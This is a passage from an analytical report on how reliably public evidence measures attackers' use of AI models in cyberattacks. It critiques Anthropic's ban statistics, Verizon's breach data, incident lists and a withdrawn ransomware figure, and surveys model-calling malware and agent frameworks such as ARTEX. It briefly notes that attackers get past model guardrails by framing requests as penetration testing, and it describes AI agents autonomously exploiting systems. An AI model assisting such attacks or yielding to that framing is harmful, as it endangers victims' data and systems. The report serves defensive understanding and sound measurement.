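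Guru and colleagues want to catch that user before there is a victim. They also want to catch a beginner who accidentally produces a dangerous program while experimenting, and whose score for intent would be zero. Adding the scores makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate. But a user can get a medium score without having harmed anyone or intended to. The researchers say that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

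The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Anthropic considers lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user. The difference may partly reflect how the score is calculated, because a score that increases with impact and the model's contribution will tend to be higher for someone working inside a victim's network.

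The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. The number also varied little with skill, averaging about 16 for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who could not do it themselves. That is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it, since an unskilled user can ask about as many techniques as an expert does and fail at most of them.

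The share of accounts in the study rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Nearly all of this increase seems to come from accounts moving from low to medium, because very few were rated any higher. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which used an earlier version of the same data with 793 accounts, says that Anthropic rated fewer than 1 percent of them high or critical. The cutoff between low and medium is also near the middle of the scores, where many accounts are clustered, so a modest increase in typical scores could move many of them above it.

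### How much better detection could explain

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Some arithmetic shows how large that contribution could be.

Suppose that the attackers using Claude did not change during the year. In the first half, Anthropic bans 1,000 of them, of whom 335 score medium or higher for risk and 665 score low. In the second half, its tools catch the riskier users at twice the earlier rate and the low-risk users at the same rate as before, so Anthropic bans 670 riskier users and 665 low-risk ones. The riskier share of bans rises from 33.5 percent to about 50 percent, although no attacker has become more dangerous.

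In general, if *r* is how much more readily Anthropic catches riskier users, relative to the rest, than it did in the first half, then

share rated medium or higher = 0.335*r* ÷ (0.335*r* + 0.665).

| Relative improvement in catching riskier users (*r*) | Riskier users banned | Others banned | Riskier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 335 | 665 | 33.5% |
| 1.5 | 503 | 665 | 43% |
| 2 | 670 | 665 | 50% |
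| 2.54 | 851 | 665 | 56.1% |

An improvement of about two and a half times would thus produce the whole rise. Anthropic would also get the same shares if it caught dangerous users as often as before but caught fewer of the others, or wrote up fewer of them in enough detail to include.

It is hard to say whether a factor of 2.5 is realistic. Anthropic investigated both GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 during the study year, and it often builds new classifiers after an investigation, so it probably got better at recognizing serious attackers. Better detection may also have raised the scores, because Verizon lists the number of "detection hits" among the signals behind Anthropic's ratings. If more sensitive tools flag the same behavior more often, the same user will be rated riskier.

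The study could also understate the rise. If the most capable attackers learned to hide, for example by splitting their work among stolen API keys, Anthropic would have missed more of them in the second half. The small shift toward account discovery and automated data theft is consistent with a real change in behavior, but it is much smaller than the jump in risk ratings. Anthropic could test these explanations by applying the same detection tools and scoring method to its stored records from both halves. Until it does, the study is good evidence of what banned users asked for, but not of how fast the danger is growing.

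### What Verizon found in breaches

Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells forensic investigations, publishes an annual study of security incidents. Almost a hundred organizations contribute data, including investigation firms, police forces and insurance brokers. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed data breaches. Its evidence on attackers' use of AI comes mainly from accounts that Anthropic banned, so it can't independently confirm Anthropic's study. But unlike Anthropic, Verizon asked whether the techniques attackers sought Claude's help with were unusual.

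MITRE publishes a list of known malicious programs and hacking tools, with the techniques each one uses. Verizon looked up how many of these programs already used each technique in Anthropic's data. The median was 55, so most users wanted help with things that dozens of existing tools already do. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example.

Verizon concluded from this that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. This is consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about their cases. But the test could not have detected a completely new technique, because Anthropic had sorted everything into ATT&CK's existing categories. A technique that defenders know may also be new to the attacker using it, and Verizon notes that AI can put methods within reach of less skilled attackers.

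Verizon could also compare what attackers asked AI models for with how breaches began. Phishing made up 44 percent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network. It was the starting point for 16 percent of breaches, the same share as the year before, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026). One might expect that share to have grown if AI made phishing much more effective. Verizon suggests that more fluent messages may not have raised phishing's success rate against the organizations in its data.

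This is one of the few comparisons of attackers' use of AI with outcomes, and the result counts against large uplift in phishing. But the 16 percent is only a share, so it would have stayed the same if phishing and every other way in had doubled together. Better e-mail filters could also have offset better phishing messages. And Verizon leaves out fraud against private individuals, where fluent messages might help criminals more.

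Exploiting software flaws accounted for 32 percent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into systems. It had also become the most common way for breaches to begin, at 31 percent. The two figures are close by coincidence, and the second covers all breaches, whether or not the attacker used AI.

Several readers missed the difference. The headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national cyber response team, includes the words "AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks in 31% of Recent Data Breaches". Hackread's news article *Verizon DBIR* has a similar headline. Verizon made the mistake easy in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), by giving the 31 percent figure and then saying in the same sentence that AI is accelerating attacks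 "from months to hours".

Verizon's breach data end in October 2025, more than five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Verizon warned that its assessment of AI might be out of date by the time the report appeared. As an appendix to the report explains, the data cover only organizations that suffered a breach, detected it, and reported it or had someone else report it. They leave out attacks that failed or that nobody discovered.

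### A public list of 289 incidents

Miessler's list, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), covers attacks that used any AI model, reported by any publisher. On November 17, 2026, it contained 289 operations since January 2023 in which a published source stated or credibly suspected that the attackers had used AI. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) explains that he wanted to know how much attackers really use AI and with what tools. He also built a companion index of agent frameworks.

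Each entry has a grade for the strength of the evidence:

| Grade | What it requires | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence, such as telemetry, recovered prompts or malware that calls a model | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from artifacts, such as code that looks machine-written | 110 |
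| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim | 33 |

The grades cover only whether attackers used AI, so an incident can be "confirmed" even if the model contributed little or the attack failed. For instance, all five state-linked groups that Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed in February 2024 count as confirmed incidents, though OpenAI judged that its models had given them only limited help.

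An incident can also be labelled "confirmed" without a second party having checked it. Only 57 of the 289 incidents have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. Since 146 incidents are confirmed, at least 89 of those lack a second independent publisher. Many of them depend on what an AI company reports about its own users.

Miessler also records how much of each attack the AI carried out. It assisted a human in 197 incidents, was semi-autonomous in 67, and ran on its own in 25. The site counts the last two groups, 92 incidents in total, as cases in which AI did attack work.

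| Year | Incidents | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

(The newsletter that announced the list gives slightly lower figures, 286 incidents in all and 78 of 174 for 2026. Miessler adds cases as reports come out.)

The early entries are a poor baseline for hacking because many of them are deepfake fraud, in which criminals imitate someone's face or voice. These include all five incidents from 2023 and, judging by their titles, 10 of the 27 from 2024, such as a faked video call at the engineering firm Arup and an attempt to clone the voice of Ferrari's chief executive. Deepfake fraud is reasonable to track, but a voice-cloning program does not find flaws in software, so these incidents have little bearing on who should have access to a model that does. Counts used in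 arguments about releasing security-capable models should exclude them.

### Why more reports need not mean as many more attacks

The number of incidents on the list rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in 2026, with six weeks of 2026 still to go. An attack gets on the list only if the attackers used AI, someone noticed that they did, and someone published it. An increase in any of these can raise the yearly total. For example, if AI-assisted attacks increased by half and the chance that one was noticed and published also increased by half, the total would grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, which is close to the actual factor of 2.21.

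The chance that an incident is published has probably increased. AI companies only began to report on attackers among their users in 2024, and a single report can add several entries, as the February 2024 report on five groups did. Investigators have learned what machine-written code looks like. Security firms also know that attacks that involve AI get more attention.

Other features of the list could hide growth. Each entry is one operation, whatever its size, so GTG-2002's month of extortion against at least 17 organizations would count the same as one faked phone call. Reports also come late, so the totals for recent months will probably grow as other companies publish. Anthropic's September 2026 report, for example, described activity that went back to December 2025.

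The growing share of incidents in which AI did attack work is harder to explain by publicity. In 2025 there were 13 such incidents and 67 others, a ratio of about one to five. In 2026 there were 79 and 98, or about four to five. For publicity alone to explain the change, incidents in which AI did attack work would have to have become about four times as likely to reach the list, relative to the others. Editors surely prefer stories about autonomous hacking, but they already did in 2025. The detailed cases from 2025 and 2026 also describe agent frameworks that investigators had not reported in 2024. Attackers probably did start letting models carry out attacks, and the practice probably spread, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

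Companies that sell protection report different totals, mainly because they define an incident differently. Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, lists about 1,600 publicly reported incidents from a single year in its *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database*, more than five times as many as Miessler found in nearly four years. The database covers deepfakes and other synthetic media as well as incidents with AI agents. The trend also depends on the period. The yearly total had roughly doubled, but the total for the latest 30 days was 13 percent lower than for the 30 days before.

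CrowdStrike, which sells security software, reported that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89 percent in 2025 (News Times, *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says*, 2026). Taken literally, the figure covers all attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not they used it in those attacks. A group that once asked a chatbot to translate an e-mail might count as AI-enabled in every later attack. An earlier study shows how inaccurate a count can be on this point.

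### The withdrawn ransomware figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues dated April 2025, claimed that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors were at the MIT Sloan School of Management. The other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity vendor, and the paper urged organizations to adopt AI-powered defenses.

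The paper counted 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 (80.83 percent) to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Those 2,272 are all the recorded attacks by eight groups that the paper labeled AI-enabled. It did not examine the attacks themselves for signs of AI. LockBit, the largest group, accounted for 815. Removing the label from LockBit alone would lower the share from 81 percent to 52 percent.

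The labels had weak support. For four of the eight groups, including LockBit, the paper's table cited advisories from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that none of those advisories mentions AI. The four groups accounted for three-quarters of the supposedly AI-enabled attacks. For a fifth group, Akira, the table cited a web page that described the gang as "poised" to use AI in 2025, after the period the paper covered. FunkSec's label was probably the best supported, since the security firm Check Point had published research on that group's use of AI. FunkSec accounted for 74 attacks, less than 3 percent of the total.

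The count failed because the paper treated groups as users of AI on little evidence, and then treated every attack by those groups as driven by AI. Even perfect evidence that the groups used AI would not have justified the second step.

The figure circulated for months before many people examined the method behind it. In September 2025, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the figure "isn't theoretical" and came from comprehensive real-world data. In late October, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", and Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked its methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT had taken the paper offline by October 31. It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

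Beaumont was right about the paper, but some of his claims went beyond his evidence. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his argument that companies which respond to break-ins keep finding the same causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". Knowing how an attacker got in isn't enough to tell whether a model wrote the malware or sorted the stolen files. Anthropic had described criminals using Claude to develop ransomware two months earlier. Nobody had measured the share of ransomware attacks that involved AI in 2023 and 2024, but it was almost certainly far below 80 percent.

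### The missing denominator

The available counts mostly provide the numerator of a rate but not the denominator. For Anthropic's study, the denominator would be the number of accounts that attackers used, including those Anthropic never caught.

Anthropic's published totals of banned accounts cover bans for every reason, from fraud to use in countries where the company doesn't offer its service, so they can't substitute for a count of attackers. Anthropic reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the second half (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026). The 2025 version of the page mentions only violations of the Usage Policy as a reason for bans, while the later versions add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The almost eightfold increase between the last two periods therefore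 doesn't show that there were eight times as many attackers.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each publish how many accounts they ban for cyber misuse each month, how they found those accounts and when they changed their detection tools. They could also estimate how many attackers they miss by having people review a random sample of accounts that no tool had flagged. Attackers are so rare that sampling all accounts at the same rate would require an enormous sample, so the companies could sample accounts that do security work at a higher rate and correct for this in the estimate.

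The denominator is easier to get for the share of breaches that involve AI, because Verizon's contributors already describe thousands of breaches in a common format. They could add a field for AI with three possible answers: the investigators found signs of it, looked and found none, or did not look. The last answer matters because a breach that nobody examined for AI provides no evidence of how often attackers use it. Verizon already leaves unknown values out of its sample sizes for this reason. MITRE has a site where companies can report incidents confidentially, but Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes it as a place to report malicious acts against AI systems, so it would need a wider remit to cover breaches in which attackers used AI.

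AI companies and investigators could estimate the total number of AI-assisted intrusions by comparing their records through a trusted intermediary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies know of 100 intrusions in which attackers used their models, that investigators working from the victims' side have identified 60 such intrusions, and that 12 are on both lists. The investigators have then found 12 percent of the cases the AI companies know about. If they found the same share of all the others, the total is 60 ÷ 0.12, or 500. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a later catch. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an intrusion more likely to be on the other. Careless attackers would probably show up on both, in which case the real total would be higher than 500.

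## What investigators find in breached networks and in malware

Investigators who respond to a break-in can often reconstruct what the intruder did, but they rarely see what the intruder asked a model. The prompts are on the attacker's computer or in the records of an AI company that may not know about the victim. Investigators therefore infer the use of AI from artifacts. They can usually document the damage better than an AI company can, but they know much less about what the model contributed. They can also detect attackers who run open-weight models, which no developer monitors.

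Most of these investigators work for companies that sell cybersecurity. Google, which publishes the longest-running series of reports on the subject, announced the latest one in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post that also promotes a defense product built on its Gemini models.

### Signs of a model at work

Investigators rely on five main kinds of evidence, which differ a good deal in strength.

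| Sign, strongest first | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's server left open, with instructions for AI agents, logs and results | Which jobs the agents did, and sometimes which ones a person did | The server may belong to a researcher, and agents may record successes that never happened |
| Malware that contains prompts and contacts a model | That its author built it to use AI | The program may be an experiment that never reached a victim |
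| An agent framework's control panel at an address that victims' machines contacted | That the attacker had the framework running during the operation | The attacker may have done much of the work by hand |
| Code style and comments | That a model probably wrote some of the code | Honest programmers use models too, and an attacker can remove or imitate the style |
| Fast, regular or persistent activity | That software carried out the steps | Ordinary scripts are also fast and regular |

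Investigators rarely find open servers, but these can show how people and models divided the work. TrendAI, Trend Micro's business-security division, analyzed three servers that attackers had used against organizations in Japan (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026). One attacker left almost all the work to CyberStrikeAI, an agent framework made for penetration testing, in which hackers attack an organization with its permission to find its weaknesses. The framework split the work among 44 agents and produced identically formatted reports on at least 19 organizations. Another attacker led the operation personally and used a model to speed up planning and write tools. An experienced operator behind at least six campaigns seems to have used AI only to write scripts.

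The three attackers might have looked much alike to their victims, since all of them targeted exposed systems with familiar weaknesses. TrendAI could tell them apart because it had their logs and command histories, but it could not determine which models they had used. The reports on 19 organizations record tests for weaknesses, so they are not evidence of 19 break-ins.

Code style is weaker evidence, though some examples are stronger than others. Models tend to explain their code in comments, and Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes such comments in CANFAIL, malware that suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organizations. The comments marked which blocks of code had no use. The attacker had probably asked a model for harmless filler to hide the malicious part, and the model had labeled the filler, which a person trying to hide something would be unlikely to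 do. A related program, LONGSTREAM, checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times for no apparent reason.

Such traces can show that a model wrote something, but not how much the attacker needed the model's help. An expert who uses a model to save an hour of typing and a beginner who can't program may leave the same comments in their code. As more programmers use AI, its coding style will also become less useful for telling attackers apart.

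Of the signs that an intruder is using AI, speed can mislead investigators most easily. One article on agent frameworks advises defenders to look for sign-in attempts exactly one second apart, but a script of a few lines can produce that pattern without a model. Finding a sensible way around an unexpected obstacle within seconds is stronger evidence, because ordinary scripts handle only the failures their writers foresaw and people usually need longer to think. Even so, a skilled operator with well-prepared tools might look like an AI agent, at least for a while.

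Miessler's evidence grades partly follow this order, since they rank malware that calls a model above code that merely looks machine-written.

### Malware that calls a model

Google's reports come from its Threat Intelligence Group, or GTIG. The group draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, on records of how people use Gemini, and on its own research into threat actors. GTIG therefore sees both attackers' prompts and victims' networks, though seldom for the same attack. A single report can mix attempts that Google saw on its own service with break-ins that Mandiant investigated.

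In November 2025, Google reported the first malware it had found that used language models while running, including programs it named PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. These programs got some of their instructions from a model instead of arriving with all of them, as conventional malware does. Their code could therefore differ from one run to the next, which would give security software less to recognize. Google called the approach "still nascent".

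PROMPTFLUX prompted Gemini to rewrite its code to avoid detection, but Google regarded it as an experiment and had no evidence that it could compromise a victim. Russian military hackers, however, deployed PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It prompted an open-weight Chinese model, hosted on a public platform, for commands to collect documents and system information. This confirmed that a state service had put a model inside working malware, but it was poor evidence of uplift, because any competent programmer could have written the same commands into the program beforehand.

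HONESTCUE, which Google described in February 2026, requested code from Gemini that would download and run the next piece of malware. Google again presented this as an experiment. Google observed the program's requests to the model, but whether the method would make attacks more successful was still a guess.

PROMPTSPY, Android malware described in the May report, went further by sending Gemini a description of what was on the phone's screen and receiving instructions on where to tap. The security company ESET, which discovered it, first reported a narrow use, keeping the malicious app open. Google found that the malware's author had kept the goal separate from the rest of the prompt, so an operator could supply a new one, and inferred that the author had intended a wider range of uses. That inference is reasonable, but Google did not describe the malware pursuing other goals on victims'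 phones or say how many phones it had infected.

Malware of this kind needs access to a model. If the model is hosted, the model's developer can close the account and cut off the program's instructions on every infected machine. PROMPTSPY's author prepared for this by letting operators replace its API keys remotely. Attackers can also avoid the problem by using an open-weight model. In September 2026, Google reported suspected activity in which a China-linked group ran such models inside its victims' cloud systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The victims supplied the computing power, and no AI company could see the prompts.

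### PromptLock, a university prototype

The best-known misreading in this area began in August 2025, when ESET announced that it had found what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write scripts that searched, copied and encrypted a victim's files. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a service where anyone can upload a suspicious file for security companies to examine.

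Researchers at New York University had built the program to study whether a model could run a ransomware attack, and they had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. No criminal group was involved, and ESET corrected its account.

ESET was right that PromptLock contained prompts, called a model and could do much of what ransomware does. The company had also said from the start that it had not seen PromptLock in an attack and that the program looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work. But the phrase "first AI-powered ransomware" suggested a criminal product, and many readers took it that way. Investigators could tell from the code what the program did, but not who wrote it or why. To establish that criminals are using a program, they also need a victim, a ransom demand or a link to an attacker's other activity.

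The prototype was still evidence of what a model could do, but it belonged with controlled experiments rather than in counts of criminal incidents.

### The zero-day that AI may have found

Google's May 2026 report also describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups were planning to attack many organizations at once through a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Their script let someone with a valid password skip the second step of a login. Google helped the tool's maker deal with the flaw. It had not confirmed any mass attack, and believes its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented" one.

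Google inferred with "high confidence" that the criminals had used AI. The script had an unusually neat layout and was full of explanatory notes like those in teaching materials. It also gave the flaw a severity score that nobody had assigned. Models often make up such details, while a criminal would have little reason to invent an official-looking score for a secret flaw. The score is therefore good evidence that a model wrote at least part of the script.

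Google also concluded that AI had helped find the flaw, though it had less evidence for this. The flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which the tool's programmers had written into the code. Google argues that advanced models notice such errors better than traditional scanning tools, which mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. But human researchers find logic errors too, so one of the criminals could have discovered the flaw by reading the code and then asked a model to write the script.

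If a model found the flaw, a developer that withholds its best flaw-finding models may delay attacks like this one. If the model only turned a known idea into a tidy script, many older models could have done the same, and withholding a new one would have made little difference. Google did not name the model, but it did not believe the criminals had used Gemini.

By September, SiliconANGLE was describing the finding as the "first confirmed case" of criminals building a working zero-day exploit with AI. The finding was originally stated with high confidence, and no new evidence accompanied the change to "confirmed".

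### Thousands of passwords in under six hours

Google's September 2026 report describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organization's cloud systems and used them to steal login details from others. The attacker combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents. The agents scanned for weak systems, collected passwords and keys, fixed errors as they arose and switched network addresses when necessary. They obtained thousands of credentials in under six hours. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses.

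The evidence here was much stronger than code style, because Mandiant had investigated the intrusion and Google could describe the instructions that guided the agents. But outside accounts differ on what the six hours covered. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* says AI agents also carried out the initial break-in, while SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker broke in first and then assembled the framework. If SiliconANGLE is right, the six hours don't include breaking into the cloud system, which may have been the hardest step. The attacker could also have prepared some of the agents' instructions in advance.

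Nobody measured how long the same theft would have taken with conventional tools. Criminals could already automate scans for exposed passwords, and according to CyberInsider, Google found the case significant for its speed and independence rather than for any new technique. The gain was probably the hours an operator didn't have to spend fixing broken scripts.

Google also found an open server running a reconnaissance platform called Recon, with files of instructions and background knowledge for AI agents. These files are good evidence that the owners had built the platform around such agents. Recon later reappeared as a finished control panel that could sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. The number of victims may be much smaller, since one careless organization can leak hundreds of keys.

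Other activity in the report was experimental. A China-linked spying group used Gemini to design a framework that would scan and study targets by itself, but never got past trying to build it. Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system to find and exploit zero-days in real targets.

John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said at the time that people could assume all threat actors were using AI in some way. This is a sensible planning assumption for defenders, but it isn't a measurement. Treating it as one would assume away the denominator missing from the earlier counts.

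### A threshold, with some people still involved

Two months later, Google announced that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what its analysts believed was the first attack run from start to finish by AI (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The hackers' system, which Google called "exploit_agent", used several agents to watch widely used software for security updates. It ran on both leading commercial models and models on the attackers' own machines. When a patch appeared, the agents compared the old and new code, worked out which flaw the patch fixed, wrote an attack and launched it.

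Investigators had the system's code, its configuration file and data from victims on a server that the attackers used for storage. These show fairly directly how the system worked, but identifying the attackers and their targets required more inference. Google described the attackers as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, and did not name a group or a government. Comments are easy to fake, and programmers reuse each other's code, so the language of the comments is modest evidence of who the attackers were. The stolen data suggested that the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto's account does not include the number of victims or the success rate of the automatic attacks.

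Google seems to use "without a human in the loop" to mean that no person had to approve or perform a step between the appearance of a patch and the attack. People still built the system, installed it and supplied the API keys, for which the configuration file contained instructions. Google's own scale suggests less complete automation. Mancini (2026) writes in *Google*, a report for The Hill, that GTIG placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Both descriptions could be accurate if a person supervised the campaign while individual attacks ran unattended, but not if "fully automated" meant that nobody was in charge.

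The finding is also compatible with what Google had written in September about zero-days. An attack that starts from a published patch exploits an N-day, so an organization that installs the patch promptly is safe from it. The system could shorten the time organizations have to do so. A company that used to test a patch for two weeks before installing it may now be exposed for most of that period.

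Automation also produces a lot of useless code. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and probably came from models. Counting them as attacks would greatly overstate the danger, although an attacker needs only one that works.

Google reported 22 zero-days under attack in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The increase is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws, but the total includes zero-days that people found without AI, and one month is a short period. Defenders who use AI to examine attacks may also be noticing more of them. Without evidence of how attackers found each flaw, investigators can't tell how much each factor contributed to the rise.

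Hultquist was more restrained about the methods than Google was about the threshold, saying that the attacks exploited unfixed problems faster and at greater scale but involved nothing groundbreaking. In the same announcement, he urged organizations to adopt AI agents for defense, a product Google sells.

### Thirteen minutes at an internet provider

Attackers can download a ready-made agent framework instead of building their own. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, December 2026) describes Microsoft's investigation of a break-in at an unnamed internet provider that involved such a framework. It is among the most detailed public accounts of this kind of intrusion.

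The intruder entered through a web application the provider had built in-house. About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, the intruder was reading subscriber records, including names, addresses and telephone numbers. Within 13 minutes the intruder had installed web shells, small programs for controlling a server remotely, on three neighboring servers. Those servers could not connect directly to the outside, so the intruder used a server that could as a relay for the others. The recorded activity lasted a few hours, until defenders contained it.

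The main evidence linking the attack to AI was that the provider's compromised machines had communicated with an internet address that hosted a CyberStrikeAI console. Microsoft concluded that the attacker had such a console, but that this "doesn't show how each action was performed", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Microsoft could not tell how the person and the AI had divided the work.

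The intruder's behavior also hinted at the use of AI. The intruder ran several tasks at once, copying data while spreading to other machines. After a failure, the intruder changed an account name, a timing setting or a route and tried again, often within moments. One would expect such quick and varied corrections from an agent that reads error messages and revises its plan. Microsoft thought AI had probably sped up the work but did not claim that the attack was fully autonomous.

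Microsoft warned that its timings, including the 13 minutes, left out any preparation before the first recorded event, according to Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026). The attacker might have spent days studying the provider's application. The speed in the early minutes may also have depended on the victim, because the application's own files contained the details needed to reach the database and a neighboring application accepted uploaded files. A skilled person could have moved quickly too, although probably not on several tasks at once.

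Why an attack was fast may matter little to defenders, since an analyst who answers an alarm after half an hour is too late either way. But the reason matters a great deal when deciding whether to release a model. An attack that took 30 minutes is weak evidence of uplift if an expert with scripts could have done it as quickly, and strong evidence if it would otherwise have taken a team a day. Microsoft had no comparison with what attackers could have done without AI.

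Microsoft described seven other intrusions that it considered likely to have involved AI. The victims included a government body, a retailer, a national rail operator and two educational institutions. The evidence was weaker than in the internet provider's case. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) explains that the intrusions shared a way of naming tasks, a style of writing commands and a pattern of trying, failing and correcting. Microsoft could not connect them to a single console, operator or campaign. *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms* (Geller, 2026) keeps Microsoft's caution by calling all seven "likely AI-enabled". Counting them in the same category as the internet provider's case would overstate the evidence.

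### ARTEX after its removal

ARTEX, another penetration-testing framework, became the best-known case of its kind in the autumn of 2026. Its developer, whom the press identified as the Chinese security engineer Li Puhua, had published it on GitHub that summer. The framework can use almost any language model to scan a target, choose attacks and carry them out. The FBI traced malicious use back to at least August. On October 8 the developer said that attackers had abused the tool, denied responsibility for their crimes and took the code down.

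By then other people had copies, and an English translation went online the day the original disappeared. Intezer, a security vendor, searched internet scans from June 1 to November 24 for ARTEX control panels, which are easy to recognize because every version shows the same browser icon. It found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The number of new panels had risen from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

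These numbers show that removing the code did not stop its spread, but not how many attackers adopted it. Many of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers, and Intezer counted internet addresses, so a panel that moved to a new server was counted twice. Half of the panels stayed online for eight days or less, and about 4,200 were online in the last week of the study. The count would also miss panels hidden from the public internet, as careful attackers' panels presumably are.

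It is also unclear whether the removal attracted users. The tool was already spreading, with more than 800 panels before October 8, and news coverage of its abuse would have drawn attention even without the removal. As with open model weights, the developer could stop offering the tool but could not recall existing copies. Unlike model weights, however, ARTEX is useless without a separate model. A model developer who recognizes the framework's requests can still refuse them if the attacker uses a model the developer hosts.

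Many attackers do not use the models most likely to refuse. The FBI's November alert on ARTEX, as quoted by Decipher, found that Chinese models were the most common in the attacker-controlled copies that analysts had examined. Cheap DeepSeek models dominated, partly because they showed a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". This could mean that holding back the best American models would hardly affect such attackers, or that existing safeguards and higher prices had already driven them to weaker models. It is unclear from the alert which explanation is right, and the copies that analysts could examine may not be typical.

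The FBI linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, according to Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints part of the alert. In another campaign, attackers went through customers of a cloud backup service and tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 other organizations. The alert does not give the number of successful sign-ins. Some intruders went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours.

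The FBI also wrote that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex operations against many targets. This claim has the most bearing on uplift, but the alert's published examples do not show whether it is true, because they describe what attackers achieved and not how skilled they were. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, notes that the alert draws on research by others, so the FBI's statement and the security companies' reports are not entirely independent evidence.

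The reaction to ARTEX also shows how readily people link a frightening tool to unrelated problems. The FBI published its alert on November 13, while outages were disrupting Microsoft's office software and American air traffic. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that ARTEX had caused any of the outages, and officials had not attributed them to cyberattacks.

All such frameworks run on the attacker's server, so nothing called ARTEX may ever be on the victim's machine. Unless the attacker leaves the server open or the victim's computers contact a recognizable panel, investigators have to work from behavior alone. In November 2026, Miessler's index of open-source frameworks tracked 154, of which published reports had placed 14 in real attacks by 26 groups. Seven were connected to confirmed breaches. These counts may leave out attacks in which investigators could not identify the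 framework.

The 14 are about 9 percent of the total. Most of the other 140 may be hobby projects that no attacker has touched, but attackers have probably used some of them without anyone noticing. Miessler acknowledges that the index contains gaps and mistakes. It is more useful for identifying tools that attackers have certainly tried than for measuring how many they use.

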